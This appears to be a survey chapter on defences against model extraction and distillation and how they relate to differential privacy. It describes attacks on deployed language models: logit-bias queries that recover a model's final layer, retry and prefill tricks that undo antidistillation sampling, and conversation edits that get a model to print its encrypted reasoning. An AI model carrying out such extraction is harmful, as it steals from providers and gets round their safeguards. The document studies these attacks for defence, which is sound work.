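The attacker first trains 128 encoders on public data and applies several known defences to them. For each defence, the attacker trains one network to detect altered features and another to restore the originals. During the attack, the attacker runs each of the target's answers through the detectors. If a defence is detected, the matching network restores the features before the copy trains on them. The detectors were usually more than 98% accurate on simpler datasets and slightly less on harder ones.

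Ren and colleagues tested three simple perturbations: keeping only the largest features, rounding, and adding Gaussian noise. They added BESA to three existing copying attacks. These are some of the accuracies for classifiers built on the copied encoders.

| Dataset and attack | Defence | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SSLGuard | Largest features only | 79.7% | 97.2% |
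| MNIST, SSLGuard | Rounding | 72.7% | 96.2% |
| MNIST, SSLGuard | Gaussian noise | 75.4% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10, StolenEncoder | Gaussian noise | 62.3% | 78.6% |
| SVHN, Cont-Steal | Rounding | 63.1% | 71.0% |

The recovery network has learned what unaltered features look like, so it can reduce noise without averaging repeated queries. An attacker with public data may therefore need far fewer queries than averaging would require.

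BESA also helped when the attacker had never trained on the provider's defence, though often by less. For the first attack on MNIST, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 64.5% when the unfamiliar defence kept only the largest features. Ren and colleagues did not test BESA against the reverse sigmoid, prediction poisoning or ModelGuard, so these gains don't show how well it would reverse a designed perturbation.

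### Stored errors in decisions

Some services return a decision instead of a score. For example, the hospital might predict the cost or benefit of five follow-up services for a patient, then calculate the cheapest plan that fits a fixed budget. Clinics would see the plan but not the predicted costs.

Hiding the costs doesn't necessarily protect the model. In *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026) prove that for many such problems, including ones with a budget, the decisions alone determine a linear prediction model up to a common scale factor. This factor doesn't matter, because doubling every cost leaves the best plan unchanged. Their attack fits a model under which all the observed plans would be optimal, then queries patients for whom that model predicts nearly equal total costs for two plans.

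Their defence changes decisions only near such ties. It works as follows:

1. The system calculates the best plan from the predicted costs.
2. It looks for neighbouring plans that would become optimal if the list of costs, treated as an arrow, turned by an angle of at most ε.
3. If there are none, it returns the best plan.
4. Otherwise, it picks at random from the best plan and those neighbours, and stores the choice. Whenever the same set of candidates comes up again, it returns the stored choice.

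Because the system stores one choice for each set of candidates, slightly changing a query doesn't produce a new random answer, as it does with persistent noise. But storing the choice also turns the randomness into a consistent bias. Suppose the hospital applied this idea to its cutoff of 620, with "yes" and "no" both candidates between 610 and 630. If the stored choice were "no", the service would behave exactly like a model with a cutoff of 630. An attacker could find 630 by repeatedly halving the range, and the copy would agree with the service on every patient. An attacker who also knew the width of the zone could narrow the original cutoff down to 620 or 640.

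The cost to customers has a proven limit. Regret is how much more the returned plan costs than the best one, according to the model's own predictions. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that

average regret ≤ L·ε·(average length of the cost arrow)

where L is the greatest distance between any two plans. With five services, each at a level between 0 and 1, L is at most √5. At ε = 0.0015 radians, the average regret is then at most 0.34% of the average length of the cost arrow.

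They also prove a minimum error for the copy, measured as the angle between its predicted costs and the original's. If ψ is the angle from a patient's true costs to the nearest tie and m is the number of candidate plans, the expected error is at least the average of

ψ·(1 − 1/m)

A patient with only one candidate plan adds nothing to this average, and a patient with two adds half of ψ. The limit applies to an attacker who treats every returned plan as optimal and fits a model that explains them all. More queries don't help that attacker. An attacker who allows for stored errors might do better, and the researchers leave that case to future work.

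In simulations with up to 3,000 queries, the attacks recovered the undefended model almost perfectly. With the defence set to ε = 0.0015, the copies retained some error. At modest levels of regret, the defence harmed the copy more than Gaussian noise added to the predicted costs. It worked best against attackers who concentrated on near-ties, because those queries were the most likely to return a false answer. These results favour designed errors over random ones, but only against attackers who assume the answers are correct.

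### Why misleading answers can still reveal a patient

None of these defences makes the answers differentially private with respect to the training data. DP noise has to be scaled to the largest change that one record could cause in the answers, whereas these defences set their perturbations by how much distortion customers would tolerate and how much worse the copy would become.

A fixed rule such as the reverse sigmoid shows the problem most clearly. Suppose the hospital's model gives a certain patient a score of 0.83 if Anna's record was in the training data and 0.80 if it wasn't. With the settings used earlier, the service returns 0.78 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. The answer 0.78 therefore has a probability of 1 with Anna's record and 0 without it. The DP inequality becomes

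1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

which holds only if δ is 1, meaning no protection at all. For a fixed rule to satisfy DP with a smaller δ, its answer could never change when one record changed. Since changing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other, the service would have to give the same answer whatever data the hospital had.

ModelGuard-S often returns the same answer for 0.83 and 0.80, but when no stored answer is close enough, it returns the model's exact score. If that happens on a query about Anna, an attacker gets the number needed for a membership attack such as LiRA. Adaptive misinformation could make members easier to spot. Models tend to be more confident about their training records, so this defense is more likely to give real answers for those records and false ones for similar records outside the training data.

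A perturbation described as differentially private may not protect the training data either, because the guarantee may cover something else. In *One Parameter Defense*, Ye, Shen and colleagues (2022) replace each score with a nearby value chosen at random, then rescale the scores to add up to 1. They apply the DP definition to two similar lists of scores instead of two training sets, and say explicitly that they protect the scores. Their method also preserves the order of the classes, so if removing Anna's record changes the model's top label for some patient, the returned label always changes too. DP for the training data would not allow this.

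Designed noise had already failed to stop some membership inference attacks. *MemGuard* (2019) adds such noise to scores to fool the classifier that an attacker uses to separate members from non-members. It finds a small change that would mislead such a classifier, then applies it with a probability calculated to keep the distortion within a limit. The limit keeps the scores useful but doesn't restrict what an attacker could infer. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, reports that Song and Mittal later found models protected by MemGuard still vulnerable to attacks based on simple measures of the model's output.

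An attacker testing for membership can ignore the scores, just as one copying the model can. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes how to estimate a model's confidence from its labels. The attacker gradually alters Anna's test results and records how far they can move before the prediction changes. Changing the prediction tends to take larger alterations if the record was in the training data. MemGuard disguises only the scores, so it had almost no effect on these attacks.

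According to *OSLO* (2024), earlier label-only attacks typically needed many queries and found few members when they had to keep false alarms rare. Returning only labels can therefore increase the number of queries needed for membership inference, as it does for copying. But unlike DP, it sets no limit on what an attacker might learn about Anna.

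## What changes when the output is generated text?

A classifier gives the same answer to the same query unless someone adds noise, but a language model's replies are usually random even without added noise. Suppose the hospital trains a language model on its doctors' notes and sells access to it. A clinic describes a patient and receives a few paragraphs of advice. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the service draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A clinic that sends the same description twice may therefore get two different replies.

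The randomness of sampling does little to prevent copying, because an attacker wants to learn the probabilities. Suppose that after the words "The patient should return in", the model gives "two" a probability of 70% and "six" 30%. In 1,000 replies that reach this point, "two" will appear about 700 times, give or take 14. A student model trained on those replies will also learn to write "two" about 70% of the time. Every sampled token is a genuine example of how the model writes, unlike the false answers introduced by flipping some of a classifier's labels.

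### Temperature and the exponential mechanism

Many services let customers adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature, written τ. If z is a token's logit, the service draws that token with a probability proportional to

exp(z/τ)

At τ = 1, the model's probabilities stay as they are. At τ = 2, the 70% for "two" falls to 60%, and at τ = 0.5 it rises to 84%. An attacker who knows τ can undo the change by raising the odds to the power τ.

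DP has a standard method for choosing one item from a list, the exponential mechanism, and its formula looks almost the same. Each item r gets a score u(D, r) that depends on the dataset D, and the mechanism picks r with a probability proportional to

exp(ε·u(D, r)/(2S))

Here S is the sensitivity of the scores. If the scores are logits, the two formulas match when ε = 2S/τ.

Temperature sampling would therefore satisfy DP if the hospital could prove a limit on S. If Anna's record could move any logit by at most 0.01, each token would have an ε of 0.02 at τ = 1, and a 500-token reply would have a total ε of 10 under basic composition. But ordinary training provides no such limit. If the model memorised a sentence from Anna's notes, her record might raise the logit of the next word by 10, and the formula would give an ε of 20 for that single token.

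The hospital could force a limit by squeezing all the logits into a range of width 10. It would then need a temperature of 1,000 to get an ε of 0.02 per token. At that temperature, the most likely token would be only 1% more likely than the least likely one, so the replies would be strings of random words. The private text generation systems described earlier avoid this by mixing in the predictions of a public model.

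A high temperature is also a poor defence against copying. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on mathematics problems. By the time training on the text left a student model worse off than no training, the original model's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

### What token probabilities reveal

Some services have returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to recover the exact weights of a model's final layer, apart from an ambiguity that no attack of this kind can fully remove.

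A language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, then multiplies that list by a matrix W to get one logit for each token. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while h is only 2,048. If h were 2, every list of logits would be a mixture of the same two lists, and an attacker who had seen two lists of logits could write any later one as a combination of them. In general, the attacker can find h by collecting logits for random prompts until each new list is a combination of earlier ones. For an open model with h = 2,048, this happened after about 2,048 prompts. The collected logits also give W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

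Commercial services didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the logit of any token, for example to stop the model from using a word. An attacker can add a large bias B to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the token R that was already the most likely. If y is a returned log-probability, then for each of the four

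z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each query therefore reveals four logits relative to that of R, and the attacker repeats this for as many tokens as necessary.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. They also spent about $200 to find h for a version of GPT-3.5, and estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost about $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the sizes they found. The attack didn't produce a working copy of any model, because a final layer can't generate text by itself and the researchers saw no obvious way to extract the layers beneath it.

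Adding noise to the logits could stop this attack, but Carlini and colleagues warn that it could also make the service less useful. They ran preliminary tests with persistent noise and describe a trade-off between protection and usefulness. The very small errors introduced by storing a 7-billion-parameter model's weights with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16 gave no protection, and the attack found h with the same number of queries.

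"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" also proposes a more selective use of noise. The provider adds extra columns to the final weight matrix W and multiplies them by random numbers, keeping their effect small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged. In a demonstration, a model with width h = 768 appeared to have h = 1,024. This hides the model's width, but it isn't meant to make the text less useful for training a student model.

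If a provider withholds the probabilities but still lets customers set biases, the attack still works but takes more queries. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses it, and the bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the top one. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as with log-probabilities.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that few deployed models now return token probabilities. An attacker can still train on the text, which can include the reasoning as well as the answer if the model solves problems step by step.

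### Choosing words that harm a student

Savani and colleagues' antidistillation sampling changes which tokens the service draws, so that the text still reads as the model's own but teaches a student badly. Like prediction poisoning, it uses a stand-in for the attacker's student. It works as follows:

1. The provider chooses a set of test problems and calculates the gradient g of the stand-in's error on them. Moving the weights along g makes the stand-in worse at those problems.
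2. The provider saves a second copy of the stand-in with its weights moved a tiny step c along g.
3. For each new token of a reply, both copies read the text so far. Every possible next token gets a harm score, which is its log-probability under the worsened copy minus its log-probability under the original copy, divided by c.
4. The service draws the token with a probability proportional to exp(log p/τ + λ × harm score), where p is the real model's probability and λ sets the strength of the defence.

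The third step saves a lot of computation. To measure harm directly, the provider would have to train the stand-in on each possible token and test it again, perhaps 100,000 times for every word of a reply. Training on a token moves the weights in the direction that makes that token more likely, and the harm depends on how closely that direction aligns with g. The provider can measure this alignment for all the tokens at once by moving the weights along g and seeing which tokens become more likely, which takes only two runs of the stand-in.

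For example, suppose the real model gives one token 60% and another 40%, τ is 1, and the harm terms, multiplied by λ, are −0.5 and +0.5. The first token's share falls to 36% and the second's rises to 64%. The service now usually picks the second token, which is plausible but not the most likely under the real model.

In the researchers' experiments, the original model could still solve 70% of the problems, but a student trained on its text did worse than one that had never trained on it. The student was a Llama model and the provider's stand-in for it was a Qwen model, so the provider didn't need to guess the attacker's network design.

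The formula in the fourth step has the same form as the exponential mechanism, but λ has nothing to do with a privacy budget. The harm score measures how a token affects a stand-in student, and nobody calibrates it to the change Anna's record could cause.

### Attackers who delete and retry

Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich repeated the experiment with attackers who make some effort to clean up their data. They used the same models and 5,231 prompts from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They focused on settings where the original model still solved at least 70% of the problems. In this range, the defence had reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the original model's by 20%.

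Their first attacker deleted the repeated passages that antidistillation sampling often produces before training the student. This required no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence. It raised the student's accuracy well above the published result, and at every setting in this range the student did better than one trained without the text.

The next attacker resent a prompt whenever the reply reached the wrong answer, up to twice more on each pass through the problems. With 10,462 queries in total, twice the number of prompts, the student recovered almost all the lost accuracy at the three weakest settings. The defence had looked strong in its original test partly because that attacker sent each prompt only once.

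Antidistillation sampling biases every reply, so averaging many replies would not remove the bias as it would remove random noise. But each reply is a separate random draw, and some still reach the right answer by sound steps. An attacker who can recognise those replies can retry, keeping them and discarding the rest.

Libon and colleagues propose a "matched-utility budget", which bases the number of retries an attacker is allowed on how many an honest customer needs. The defence makes the service less accurate for everyone, so an honest customer who needs a correct answer will have to ask again when the first one is wrong. The attacker should get at least as many attempts. The budget is therefore the number of prompts multiplied by the average number of attempts an honest customer needs per prompt.

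If every problem had a 70% chance of a correct answer, a customer would need 1/0.7, or 1.43, attempts on average, and the attacker's budget would be about 7,470 queries. The budget would be larger if difficulty varied between problems. Suppose the model always solved half the problems and solved the other half 40% of the time. Its accuracy would still be 70%, but customers would need 1.75 attempts on average, and the budget would be about 9,150 queries. A stronger defence causes more wrong answers, which increases the budget further.

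At the stronger settings in the test, this budget restored the student's accuracy almost completely. The researchers estimated this result by interpolating between the budgets they tried. Their calculation also left out problems that the model couldn't solve in 16 attempts, so the true budget would be larger. As a check, they gave an attacker the same retries against ordinary temperature sampling, and the retries made almost no difference. The retries therefore helped by undoing the defence, not just by selecting better training examples.

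The argument is strongest for tasks like these, where an attacker can check each answer. A clinic that asks the hospital's model for advice may not know when the advice is wrong, so it wouldn't know when to retry. An attacker wouldn't know either, unless they had another way to judge the replies. The experiment doesn't show how well antidistillation sampling would work on such questions.

The last attacker used prefill, which lets a customer write the beginning of the reply for the model to continue. Starting every reply with the word "First" raised the student's accuracy by about another five percentage points. With enough queries, the student then recovered almost fully at every setting in the range. Once the reply has a sensible beginning, the rest contains much less noise. DeepSeek's service offers prefill, while Anthropic removed it from Claude models starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet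 4.6.

### Rewriting the reasoning

A provider can also let the model write normally and then alter the text. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to rewrite the reasoning so that it keeps its meaning and the correct answer but makes poor training material. The second model's instruction can simply describe this goal. In a more elaborate version, another model proposes instructions, and the researchers train stand-in student models on the rewritten text. The proposing model then bases its next proposals on the instructions that most reduce the students' performance.

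This reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, and more capable students lost more accuracy. The original model's accuracy stayed the same or improved, a clear advantage over antidistillation sampling. But Libon and colleagues point out that this test, too, assumed an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on the response.

Ma and colleagues also use rewriting to plant a watermark. A student model trained on the rewritten text learns to associate a chosen trigger with a chosen response, and the owner can later query a suspect model to test for that association. Like CREDIT, this helps prove copying after it has happened.

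Libon and colleagues also describe Fang and colleagues' 2026 information-theoretic defence, which passes the logits through a learned transformation before the service uses them. Unlike the other tests, Fang and colleagues' evaluation gave the attacker token probabilities as well as text. They still assumed one query per prompt and no clean-up, so the same criticism applies.

### Training that continues after the copy

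All these tests measured the student as soon as it had finished training on the stolen text, but a company building a competitive model would probably train it further. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, added a second stage in which the student attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. Students trained in both stages did better than those trained in only one.

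The second stage, reinforcement learning, removed most of the effect of antidistillation sampling. The researchers tested three strengths of the defence, which lowered the original model's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students of the two weaker versions were almost as accurate as a student of the undefended model. They also outperformed a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the altered text was still useful for copying the model. Only the strongest version did lasting damage to the student, but it also made the original model too inaccurate to offer as a service.

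For the same reason, they tested the most common commercial protection, which is to show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Their attacker gave each summary and final answer to a weak language model and asked it to write out the missing steps. The reconstruction could differ from the hidden original as long as it helped the student model solve some problems it couldn't solve before, because reinforcement learning could then make the student solve them reliably.

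The researchers tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They had also obtained the full reasoning of the first two through a security flaw, so they could compare the reconstructed reasoning with the original. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on the reconstructed reasoning did about as well on the harder mathematics problems as those trained on the original. The students had at most 3 billion parameters, and the researchers tested only mathematics.

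In the companies' own tests, student models trained on full reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. The Chinese reporter 许 writes in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on a programming benchmark. Those trained on the full text scored 80.4%, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports a similar finding from OpenAI for programming and defensive security tasks, where the advantage of full reasoning remained after a light round of reinforcement learning.

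These results may not conflict. Programming tasks are longer than mathematics problems, so a summary may leave out more that matters, and a light round of reinforcement learning may not be enough to close the gap. Neither account mentions training students on reconstructed steps, the main feature of Javaheri and colleagues' attack. A score of 71.8% is high for a model that learned from summaries, so summarising can slow an attacker but still reveals a lot.

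### What providers do in practice

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. Limiting each account's queries would therefore do little to prevent copying unless the provider could tell which accounts belonged together.

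In September 2026, three US government agencies published a joint warning, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies and describes resellers that disguise where requests come from. DeepSeek had rebutted earlier allegations of this kind, as Javaheri and colleagues note. The agencies recommend three actions:

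- detecting suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use
- subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers, so that they gain less from them
- sharing information between model providers, cloud platforms and resellers

The second recommendation is close to adaptive misinformation and Caliber, which also give false or noisy answers only to suspicious queries or accounts. Most customers would lose nothing. But if the hospital wrongly suspected a clinic, it would send that clinic altered medical advice without saying so, which is worse than refusing to answer. The NSA, CISA and FBI also report that the companies use quality checks to detect countermeasures, so some would probably notice and discard altered text.

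Providers' own accounts focus more on keeping the reasoning hidden. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This figure measures how much hidden reasoning attackers obtained, not how much worse their models became, and attackers can still train on answers and summaries.

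One of these measures protects Claude's reasoning, which the interface returns to customers in encrypted form. Customers send it back with their next message so that the model can continue from it. Attackers found that they could get the model to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before each block of reasoning are unchanged. If they aren't, it returns an error or, if the customer prefers, removes the block and continues. On several models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. The rule against editing covers every interface account on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four others it covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026.

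许 describes two more layers of defense. The first is a classifier that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language, and wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 requests. The second sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying, and since September 24 these accounts have also been charged for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack, and says that turning distillers away has cost it a meaningful amount of revenue.

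OpenAI has taken similar steps. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attackers who got its models to reproduce their hidden reasoning without breaking the encryption. The later *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a defence that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The service also scans a model's requests to outside tools for hidden reasoning, and drops the stored reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message.

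O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to see when an automated process is going wrong. Javaheri and colleagues similarly argue that removing steps from an answer, such as a proof, would hinder a researcher who needed it as much as an attacker. They therefore expect more from defences that look for patterns across many queries, although those patterns are hard to find when attackers spread their queries over many accounts.

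Very little of this is noise in the sense of the earlier sections:

| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| Temperature sampling | Random noise that follows the model's own probabilities |
| Noise added to logits | Random noise |
| Antidistillation sampling | Random sampling with a designed bias |
| Trace rewriting, altered responses for suspected distillers | Designed changes to the text |
| Removing token probabilities or prefill, summarising or encrypting reasoning, preserved thinking | Withholding information or closing a route to it |
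| Classifiers for extraction attempts | Detecting requests, then withholding the answer |
| Monitoring use, sharing intelligence, banning accounts | Detecting accounts |

None of these measures gives a DP guarantee for the training data. If the hospital's model had memorised a sentence from Anna's notes, a rewrite that kept the reply's meaning could also keep what the sentence says about her. A summary might leave it out, and Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that summaries stop models from revealing memorised passwords. But nothing limits how often a summary would fail. Detecting distillers wouldn't help Anna if the sentence appeared in a reply to an ordinary clinic that had asked a single question.

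## Can one layer of noise serve both purposes?

The same noise can hide a patient and hinder copying, but only if it is large enough to make many of the answers wrong. The noise that hides one patient is usually far too small to hide the model's function, and the main obstacle to copying is then the limit on the number of answers.

### How much noise each purpose needs

DP noise has to cover the most that one record could change an answer. That amount shrinks as the hospital gathers more patient records, because each record becomes a smaller part of the data. Noise against copying has to be comparable to the margin between the possible answers, as in Caliber, and that margin doesn't shrink as the data grows. If a patient is likely to return to hospital, a model trained on a million records should predict the return about as strongly as one trained on 10,000.

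The limit that van der Maaten and Hannun proved for linear models, which is inversely proportional to the number of records, can be used to quantify this. The earlier example had 100 answers at a total ε of 1. A patient with a confidence score of 0.83 has log-odds of about 1.6, so the noise reverses the answer only if it exceeds 1.6 in the wrong direction.

| Training records | Scale of Laplace noise needed for DP | Chance that it reverses this patient's answer |
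|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 0.28 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.028 | practically zero |

With 10,000 records, the DP noise would also obstruct an attacker, but clinics would get the wrong answer for more than a quarter of patients like this one. With a million records, the patients would have the same privacy guarantee, but an attacker would receive almost exact scores. To keep obstructing the attacker, the hospital would have to leave the noise at 2.8 and give up the accuracy it gained from the extra data.

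### A vote that hides a patient but not the model

The vote among 250 classifiers, with Laplace noise of scale 20 and an ε of 0.1 per answer, gives a similar result. If the counts are g votes apart and the noise has scale b, the noise changes the winner with probability

½ · e^(−g/b) · (1 + g/(2b))

For a vote of 200 to 50, g is 150, so the probability that noise flips the answer is ½ · e^(−7.5) · (1 + 3.75), or about 0.13%. By the 1/(1 − 2ρ)² rule for flipped labels, an attacker needs only about half a percent more queries than with clean answers.

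The noise matters more when the vote is close. It reverses a vote of 130 to 120 about 38% of the time, and an attacker would need about 17 times as many queries to learn the true winner. This slows an attacker who wants to trace the decision boundary exactly, but does little to stop one who only needs a classifier that is right about most patients. The noise also becomes less effective as the data grow. With ten times as many patients, the hospital could train 2,500 classifiers, and the same noise would reverse a vote of 1,300 to 1,200 only 1.2% of the time.

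The attacker's main obstacle is still the limit on answers. Adding more noise without changing the total privacy budget raises that limit, which can help the attacker. To reverse a vote of 200 to 50 about 40% of the time, the hospital would need noise with a scale of about 370. Each answer would then have an ε of only 0.005, and a total budget of 10 would cover about 84,000 answers instead of 246. An attacker could repeat each query 130 times, take the majority answer, which would be right 99% of the time, and still label about 650 different patients. Heavy noise therefore hinders copying only if the hospital also gives fewer answers than its privacy budget would allow.

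Large noise can be hard to remove when the attacker has a limited number of queries. *ADAGE* (2025), a defence for graph neural networks, flips labels or adds Gaussian noise to the model's internal representations. It still hindered copying even when the attacker averaged up to 200 answers to each query.

### One limit and many accounts

Limiting the number of answers therefore serves both aims more than the noise does, but each aim requires a different way of counting them. A privacy budget has to cover the answers to all customers together, because customers can compare them. If the hospital gave each of 20 clinics a separate budget of ε = 10, or 246 answers, the privacy guarantee against someone who collected all 4,920 answers would weaken to about ε = 83.

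A single budget for all the clinics prevents this, no matter how many accounts an attacker opens. It also limits the total number of answers available for copying the model. But it leaves each clinic with about 12 answers, and one attacker could use up the whole budget before the clinics ask anything.

Limits aimed only at copying usually apply to each account, since a low limit on total sales would ruin the business. An attacker can get around such limits by using many accounts, as in the campaigns Anthropic described. Genuine customers could also pool their answers while staying within their own limits. If the hospital draws new noise for each account, pooling also lets them average out the noise.

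### Charging for answers in computation

A privacy budget can also serve as a meter, without any noise on the answers. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, make users solve a puzzle before they receive an answer, and make the puzzle harder for users whose queries seem to extract more information. It works as follows:

1. The owner trains a set of PATE teachers on the private data. They vote on each query, but customers never see the result.
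2. The system uses PATE's accounting to calculate how much privacy loss a noisy vote would have caused.
3. It adds this loss to the user's running total, then compares the total with what an ordinary user would have accumulated after the same number of queries.
4. The difference determines how long the next puzzle should take, and the time rises exponentially as the difference grows.
5. Once the user has solved the puzzle, the original model returns its exact answer.

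The puzzle resembles the one used in Bitcoin. The server sends a string of characters, and the user has to find an ending for it so that the hash of the whole string, a random-looking number computed from it, begins with k zero bits. The only known method is trial and error, which takes 2^k attempts on average, so each additional zero bit doubles the user's expected work. With k = 20, the user needs about a million attempts, while the server can check the solution by computing one hash.

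The meter works best against attackers who lack suitable data. If an attacker sends animal photographs to a digit classifier, the teachers give conflicting labels and the meter reading rises quickly. The table gives the total time for all queries and the accuracy of a model trained on the answers.

| Task and user | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
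| MNIST, honest user | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| MNIST, attacker with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| MNIST, attacker with similar digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, honest user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, attacker with photographs of other objects | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
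| CIFAR-10, attacker with artificial images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, attacker with similar photographs | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

Honest users waited 14% longer on MNIST and 23% longer on CIFAR-10, and their answers were as accurate as before. But the puzzles barely slowed the most successful attackers, who had images like those in the training data and trained on unlabelled images as well as the ones they had sent as queries. In another test, this attack reached 98.0% accuracy on MNIST with 100 queries, for which the puzzles added about 0.3 seconds.

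A rival clinic that queries the hospital's model with its own patients' details would be in the same position. *How to Steer Your Adversary* assumes that attackers imitate ordinary queries to avoid detection, and notes that such queries can be easy to collect for some tasks. In several cases, even the attackers with unsuitable data needed only about a day of computing, which wouldn't deter a company that wanted the model.

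Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to choose queries with low privacy loss and therefore easier puzzles. Those who had to guess the losses usually ended up with a less accurate copy. But on SVHN, using a different way of calculating privacy loss, an attacker who knew the exact losses cut the total time from 69 hours to about four minutes, while the copy's accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 88.3%. Calculating the exact losses requires the training data, although an attacker might learn to estimate them from the difficulty of earlier puzzles.

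The defence is also weak against an attacker with multiple accounts. Because the computation required rises exponentially with one user's excess, spreading the queries over 20 accounts should greatly reduce the total. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that the attacker must still solve puzzles for every account. They also suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately, so that the number of accounts makes no difference, but leave this to future work. That change would not affect an attacker whose queries look like those of an honest clinic.

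The method gives patients no DP guarantee, because the answers contain no noise. It calculates the privacy loss that would have occurred if the noisy vote had produced the answers. The puzzles may also leak a little more information about patients, since their difficulty depends on the votes of teachers trained on patients' records. To protect the patients as well, the hospital would have to make both the answers and the puzzle difficulty differentially private.

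### When one defence removes another

*Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Szyller and Asokan, 2022) classes proof of work among the defences that slow extraction without preventing it. An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to prove it afterwards, but private training can interfere with that. The paper combines DP-SGD with three ways of proving ownership.

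The first was a backdoor watermark. The owner adds 100 out-of-place images to the training data, such as traffic signs in a collection of animals and vehicles, and gives them arbitrary labels. A model that reproduces those labels probably came from the owner's. Without DP, the models reproduced 97% to 99% of them. With DP-SGD at ε = 3, this fell to 36% on MNIST, 30% on FMNIST and 12% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get about 10%. Matching 36 of 100 labels would still be hard to explain by chance, but matching 12 would not show that a model was copied.

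The definition of DP allows a model to learn this watermark. At ε = 3, under group privacy, 100 records can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^300. The watermark still disappears because clipping and noise suppress the separate, unusual adjustment to the weights that each odd image requires.

The second method, radioactive data, withstood DP-SGD better. It makes imperceptible changes to 10% of the training images, then checks whether a suspect model responds differently to the altered images and the originals. The changes push the model in a few shared directions, so they add up as a real pattern among patients would. DP-SGD reduced the signal on MNIST from 0.284 to 0.091, still well above the 0.01 that the researchers required.

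DP-SGD did not weaken the third method, dataset inference, which tests whether a suspect model behaves differently on the owner's training records than on other records. DP limits what anyone can learn about each record, but dataset inference combines evidence from many of them. The test can produce false positives, however. When Szyller and Asokan split CIFAR-10 into two halves and trained a separate model on each, it wrongly identified the second model as a copy of the first. A hospital that trained its own model on similar patients could be wrongly accused in the same way.

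Szyller and Asokan also tried training on the watermark images without DP while keeping DP-SGD for everything else. This restored the watermark to 97% on MNIST, 99% on FMNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10. They question whether the resulting model still satisfies DP. It should for the hospital's patients, provided the watermark images contain nothing about them, because training steps that use only those images are post-processing. The guarantee would not cover the watermark images themselves.

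Another solution is to put the watermark in the answers. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) tested a method that returns a deliberately wrong label for 0.2% of queries. A copy trained on the answers learns these mistakes, and the owner can check for them later. On FMNIST, the copy reproduced all of them whether or not the original model was trained with DP-SGD. On UTKFace, it reproduced 79% with DP-SGD and 78% without. The hospital's customers would receive a false prediction for about one patient in 500.

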